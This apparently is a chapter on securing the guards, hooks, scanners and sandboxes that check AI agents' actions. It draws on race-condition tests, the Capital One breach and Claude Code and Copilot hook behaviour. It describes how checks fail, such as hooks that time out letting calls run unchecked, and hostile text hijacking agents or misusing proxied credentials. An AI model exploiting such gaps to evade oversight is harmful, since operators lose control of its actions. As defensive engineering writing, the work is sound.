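In a later and larger study, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) examined what a guard should check when an agent writes. They built a test system called ShiftGuard with sixteen operations, such as deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. In each test, another user changes something after the agent reads and before it writes. Some changes make the action unsafe, while others are harmless, like a note added to an order. Zheng and colleagues recorded 3,456 proposals from three AI models and replayed the same proposals against each guard, so any difference in the results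 came from the guard.

They also ran scripted tests on a real PostgreSQL database, with the other user's change timed to fall exactly in the gap. Each guard made 3,520 decisions:

| When the database makes the change | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| After a separate check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
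| Only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Only if the record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The objection seems to hold under the worst possible timing, when a separate check did no better than no check. When the other users made changes at random moments, writing without a check was unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts in one busy set-up, while writing after a separate check was never unsafe in more than 0.2%. The separate check left only a very short gap because it read the record again just before the write, after the agent had finished thinking.

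The furniture shop's guard should therefore gather the facts as late as possible. If the manager takes 20 minutes to approve a large refund, the guard should gather the facts again after the approval and decide again. Repeating the decision is usually quick and does no harm because the decision is pure, but gathering the facts again can do harm because it sends the payment company a second request about the order.

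The method in the last row of the table closes the gap completely for the conditions it covers. The software sends the database a single instruction to make the change only if certain conditions are true, and the database tests them as it writes. For the lamp, the instruction could be to record a refund only if the order has none yet. The rule can be as simple as a pure guard's, but the database applies it to current facts.

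This works only if the facts are in the system that makes the change. When Zheng and colleagues kept permissions in a separate service, 9.1% of writes were unsafe under forced timing, because someone could withdraw a permission between the check and the write. With random timing, the figure was at most 0.5%. They suggest that the system making the change verify proof of the decision. A payment company would have to offer something similar before the shop could attach conditions to a refund made through it.

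The rule also has to include every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their rules didn't mention, and in every trial all five got past the guard that checked safety conditions. One was deleting a file just after another record had begun to refer to it. The version check stopped three of the hazards, but the other two involved changes in a different table, and no guard in the comparison caught them.

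Adding a reference check to the delete instruction fixed the file problem when the new reference was already stored. The check failed in all 100 trials in which adding the reference overlapped with the deletion. The deletion became safe only when both users had to lock the file's record before doing anything. A guard's developer can't arrange this alone, because the other programs that write to the database must also lock the record first.

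The study's results on version numbers are another reason the model shouldn't supply the facts. One variant of the guard used the version number that the model had written in its proposal, and it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions across the recorded proposals. In 43.7% of its proposals, a small model called Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version. When the surrounding software stored the number instead, there were no unsafe writes.

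These percentages depend on the mix of harmful and harmless changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so they don't predict how often a real shop would have trouble. The guards and the program that scored them were also built for the same sixteen operations, and the tests used a single local database and mostly small models. The comparison between the guards is more reliable than any one figure because every guard was tested on the same cases.

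Zheng and colleagues also tested what agents do after a guard refuses an action that can't be safely retried. When the guard reported only that the version had changed, and the agent got a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agent retried 48.2% of the time. When the guard named the failed condition and gave the current value, the agent retried 1.6% of the time. A pure guard can easily return such a reason with its verdict. Each avoided retry also avoids another run of the gathering step and any side effects that step has.

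## What authority a check holds, and how to confine it

Some checks can't be pure. Suppose a museum's AI agent arranges loans of paintings, and the lending museums send it links to condition reports. A guard has to download each report to scan it for malware before the agent may open it. Other guards have to run a program or ask another AI model about the proposed action.

Sooner or later, somebody may send the museum a file that exploits a flaw in the scanner and takes control of it. The harm then depends on what the guard already had permission to do:

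| What the guard has | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Credentials, such as the password for the museum's collection database | Everything that the password opens |
| Network reach, such as a connection to the office network | A way to contact machines that outsiders can't reach |
| Write access, such as permission to change shared files | The ability to alter records or leave a program behind |

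A scanner that can only download public pages and write to a scratch folder gives an attacker very little. But sometimes an attacker only has to make the guard's server reveal its credentials, without controlling the whole guard, as happened to the US bank Capital One in 2019.

### Capital One's firewall

A web application firewall inspects incoming requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Capital One ran one on a server it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A mistake in the firewall's configuration let commands from outside reach the server, which carried them out.

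According to FBI agent Martini's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), the intruder, a former AWS engineer called Paige Thompson, then obtained the credentials of an account that belonged to the firewall. Thompson used the account to list more than 700 folders, then copied files from those the account could read. KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains that such credentials come from a metadata service and give access to whatever the server has permission to use. The firewall had permission to list and read the bank's stored files.

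A program that inspects web requests has no obvious need to read old credit card applications. According to Martini, the firewall's account didn't normally list folders, so Capital One could probably have withdrawn its permission to list them without affecting the firewall's work.

Capital One estimates that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion on Thompson's sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), puts the number of Americans at 98 million. In August 2020, the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million. OCC (2020) criticised the bank for moving major systems to the cloud without an effective way to assess the risks, and for being slow to correct the problems. Capital One also settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million,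 according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. In July 2026, Canada NewsWire's *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026) announced a $35 million settlement for Canadians outside Quebec, subject to court approval.

Thompson scanned millions of AWS addresses for weaknesses. The Ninth Circuit found that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. Permissions probably explain part of the difference, since Thompson could download data only where the credentials allowed it.

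Two US senators, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, argued that Amazon shared responsibility because Google and Microsoft had built protections against server-side request forgery (SSRF) into their clouds years earlier. Amazon blamed the firewall's configuration and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. It believed that the attacker had used request forgery, but said this was one of several methods that would have worked. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage whichever of those methods the attacker used.

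### Hooks

The checks that guard agents also often have more authority than they need. Anthropic documents that Claude Code's command hooks have the user's full permissions and run in Claude Code's environment, which may include keys for other services. A hook that only checks how the agent names its files therefore gets any keys in that environment.

A hook may also run more often than its author expects. The author can limit it to certain shell commands, but if Claude Code can't determine what a command contains, it runs the hook anyway.

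Some hooks send details of the tool call to a web service. Administrators can restrict which addresses these hooks may contact and which environment variables they may put in the request headers. The restrictions apply even to the administrators' own hooks, but they don't cover web requests that a hook makes by running a shell command.

GitHub documents several arrangements for its coding agent, Copilot:

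| Hook | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Project, user or plugin hook, with the sandbox off | The developer's machine | What the developer can reach |
| The same hook, with the sandbox on | The agent's sandbox | Roughly what the agent's shell commands can reach |
| Administrator's policy hook | The developer's machine, always outside the sandbox | What the developer can reach |
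| Hook in the cloud | A temporary machine that GitHub deletes after the job | By default, only GitHub's and Copilot's own servers |

Policy hooks run outside the sandbox, so a developer's sandbox settings can't interfere with them. But this also means GitHub doesn't confine the guards a company relies on most. GitHub advises against having policy hooks run scripts from the project folder, presumably because the agent or a stranger may have edited them.

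### Scanners and AI reviewers

Before adding a tool server to an agent, a user may want to scan the server's list of tools for hostile instructions. Such checks are needed. Anthropic, for example, reviews the servers in its directory against its listing criteria but doesn't audit their security.

The tool list usually comes from the running server. If the server is a local program, a scanner has to start it to get the list, which means running code that the user has not yet decided to trust. The program can act as soon as it starts, before the scanner can find a hostile instruction and recommend against installing the server.

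The list may not reveal much either. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file and also reports the file's size to an outside service, but whose description mentions only the writing. A scanner could start the tool's server, read the honest-looking description and approve the server.

A scanner can avoid starting the server by reading its source code or a separate copy of the tool list, if the publisher provides one. The separate copy may differ from what the server returns. If the scanner does start the server, it should do so only on a machine that has nothing worth stealing.

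AI code reviewers have a similar problem, because they read text from strangers and often have credentials to fetch the code and post comments. At CodeRabbit, a linter that ran a stranger's code could access those credentials. In 2026, security researchers again found that strangers' proposed changes could expose credentials on machines where a coding agent ran automatically.

Vendors keep secrets away from cloud coding agents in several ways, and a reviewer could use the same designs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's cloud service provides secrets during project setup and removes them before the agent starts. The agent works offline by default. A reviewer built this way should run only trusted code during setup, because setup has access to both the secrets and the network.

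Anthropic's cloud sessions never receive the user's GitHub credential. The session's machine has a temporary credential that works only for that session, and a proxy outside the machine adds the real one to requests for GitHub. An attacker whose text takes over the agent can't steal the real credential, but may still be able to misuse it by sending requests through the proxy, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. Anthropic's proxy therefore refuses some requests, such as those to delete a branch. A reviewer that only posts comments could have a stricter proxy that refuses every change to the code.

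### A disposable sandbox without credentials

For the museum, the most useful protection is probably a disposable sandbox. The guard starts a fresh, isolated machine, scans one report there, returns the verdict and deletes the machine. If the report takes control of the scanner, there are no passwords there to steal, and its changes disappear within minutes. Because each report gets its own machine, one lender's malicious file can't interfere with the scan of another's.

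A sandbox with a network connection doesn't prevent disclosure. A sandbox also can't make the verdict reliable, because a file that controls the scanner can make it report the file as clean. The museum still needs to protect whatever opens the report afterwards.

The main drawbacks are that each machine takes time to start and that some checks fail because something they need is missing. GitHub warns that when a hook's script calls a program inside Copilot's sandbox, the program may lack access to its settings or stored data. A developer who is tired of such failures may give the hook access to the whole home folder, which brings back much of the original risk.

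If a Copilot command hook crashes while checking a call, Copilot refuses the call. But if the hook runs out of time (after 30 seconds by default), or if a hook that consults a web service can't reach it, Copilot applies its normal permission rules to the call. GitHub's reason is that a slow or unreachable hook shouldn't silently block people's work.

Copilot's cloud agent has advance permission to use all its tools, so any call that goes to the normal rules runs. If a company hosted its guard on its own server and forgot to allow that server through the cloud firewall, the firewall would block the hook's request and the agent's call would run unchecked. Anyone who confines a guard should therefore test the setup by deliberately cutting the guard off and confirming that the agent's software refuses the call.

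### A proxy that also looks up names

The museum's scanner needs a network connection to download reports, so the museum also has to limit where the scanner can connect. The museum can send all of the scanner's traffic through a filtering proxy and block every other route.

The proxy should also do the DNS lookups. Otherwise, a hostile file could still leak data through the scanner's own lookups. The proxy can check each name against its rules and send no query for names it refuses.

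A proxy also catches requests that the guard's developer forgot about, but how much it blocks depends on its rules. If the museum allows only the websites of its regular lenders, someone has to add each new lender before its first report can pass. If the museum allows all public addresses, the scanner can't reach the office network but can still send data to an attacker's site.

Rules based on host names are as imprecise here as in a blocklist. Adam and colleagues, who used such a proxy in their test system, give the example of a social media site, where an agent might safely read a post but shouldn't publish one while it has private data. A proxy that reads the full request could distinguish reading from publishing. For encrypted traffic, it would have to decrypt the request, so it would have access to everything the guard sends.

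### Connecting to the address that passed the check

Rules about hostnames don't prevent DNS rebinding, in which a hostname's IP address changes after the check. LangChain eventually fixed this by connecting only to the address that passed the check. The file *ssrf.rs* in agnt_tools, a small open-source library for agents, shows how to build this in.

An earlier version of the library had the same double lookup as LangChain. In the newer version, the component that does all the lookups for the library's web client also does the check. It looks up the name once, checks all the addresses and gives the client only those that pass.

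The component also supports a list of allowed hosts. It checks this list before the lookup, so it sends no query for a host that isn't on the list.

This fix needs only a small amount of code and no extra server. It rejects a host if even one of its addresses is private, which may block a few legitimate services. It also can't detect a sensitive service that an organisation runs on a public address. The library's developers recommend the list of allowed hosts for that case.

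If the museum uses a proxy, the proxy has to apply this fix, because a scanner could check an address and then give the proxy only the host name, which the proxy would look up again.

### A log of what the guard does

The museum can also log the scanner's activity. The proxy and the sandbox should record it, because a file that controls the scanner could make it leave things out of its own log.

Capital One's logs showed that on 22 March 2019, somebody used the firewall's account to list folders several times and to copy files. The account didn't normally list folders, so an alert for that action could have revealed the theft the same day. Martini dates the first report to 17 July, almost four months later, when a stranger emailed the bank to say its data seemed to be on GitHub.

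Guards are easier to monitor than most software because they repeat the same few actions. If the museum's scanner normally downloads one file and writes to one folder, a connection to the payroll server stands out. Logging the connection doesn't undo it, though, and the log only helps if someone has decided in advance what is normal. The log may also contain private links, so the museum has to delete old entries and limit who can read it.

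### Testing a guard on actions it refuses

A developer can look for side effects before anyone relies on the guard. The simplest test is to give the guard actions it should refuse and record everything else that happens. Refused actions work best because the tool never runs. With an allowed action, it can be hard to tell whether the guard or the tool contacted a website.

Suppose the museum's guard should refuse any link from a sender who isn't a known lender, without downloading anything. A tester creates links to a domain that the tester owns, with a different host name in each, and sends them from unknown addresses. The tester then records four kinds of activity:

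| Activity | What would count as a side effect |
|---|---|
| DNS lookups | One of the host names appears in the domain's query log |
| Network connections | The guard's machine contacts any other machine |
| Programs | The guard starts another program |
| Files | A file appears, changes or disappears, other than the guard's own log |

The tester should expect none of these. Each test uses a different host name, so a name in the query log shows which test caused the lookup. The tester should also try a guard that deliberately makes a lookup and starts a program, to check that the recorder works, because a broken recorder would also leave an empty record.

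Many of the flaws in public advisories appeared only when a particular part of the input referred to something else, such as a schema, a plugin or a helper program. The tests should therefore put such references in every field that an outsider can fill in, including settings files. Each test should start with empty caches, because a stored DNS answer can hide a lookup. It is also worth testing what happens when the guard refers an action to a person and nobody answers.

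A guard that has to act needs a slightly different test. For a report from a known lender, the museum's guard should make one download through the proxy and put one file in the scratch folder. Anything more fails the test. The tester can also include a link to an imitation of an internal server and check that no request reaches it.

Such tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. They can also miss delayed effects, such as another program reading a refused value from a log the next day. If the guard consults an outside service, the tester can record what the guard sends but not what the service does with it.

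### Finding effects in the code

Writing such a test requires the developer to state which effects the guard should have. Webhook developers make a simple declaration for Kubernetes, and a guard could come with a fuller one that lists the addresses it contacts, the programs it starts and the folders it changes. Such a list takes little work to write, but like the Kubernetes declaration, it is only as accurate as the developer's knowledge, and it doesn't prevent any effects unless other software enforces it.

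Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, propose getting the list from the code. Their program traces how data can move through a tool and looks for calls to functions that write files or use the network. It covers every way the tool could run and summarizes the possible effects in what they call a synopsis. Before each tool call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with a policy.

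This alone would refuse too much, because a tool that writes to whatever path it receives could write anywhere, even if a particular call names a harmless folder. The tool's developer therefore wraps each risky operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or address against the policy for that call. The analysis then verifies that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or changed its settings.

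Adam and colleagues tried this on one tool server in three situations, each with a harmless version and a harmful one. In one of the harmful versions, the agent published a project that contained a secret key. They replayed the same recorded sessions with each form of protection:

| Protection | Harmful versions stopped | Harmless versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
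| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The team tested the method on only six cases, all of which it designed itself, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would. Using the method also takes effort, because tool developers have to add the sandboxes and somebody has to supply a suitable policy for each call. If the server is remote, the user also needs proof that it runs the same code the program analysed.

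The team applied the method to tools that agents call but not to guards, although guards would be a natural subject. For one planning tool on the server, the analysis alone showed that the tool had no outside effects, so any policy could allow it. The same result for a guard would be stronger evidence than a test that found no effects, because the analysis also covers inputs that nobody tried.

Many guards would be harder to analyse than that planning tool. The prototype works on programs written in Rust, but developers often write hooks and validators in shell or Python. Adam and colleagues expect the analysis to be less precise for languages like Python, so it would wrongly reject more tools. It also can't follow what happens inside a shell command, a database or a web service. If a guard starts a linter, the analysis can show that the guard runs another program, but it can't show whether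 that program will load a plugin from the project.
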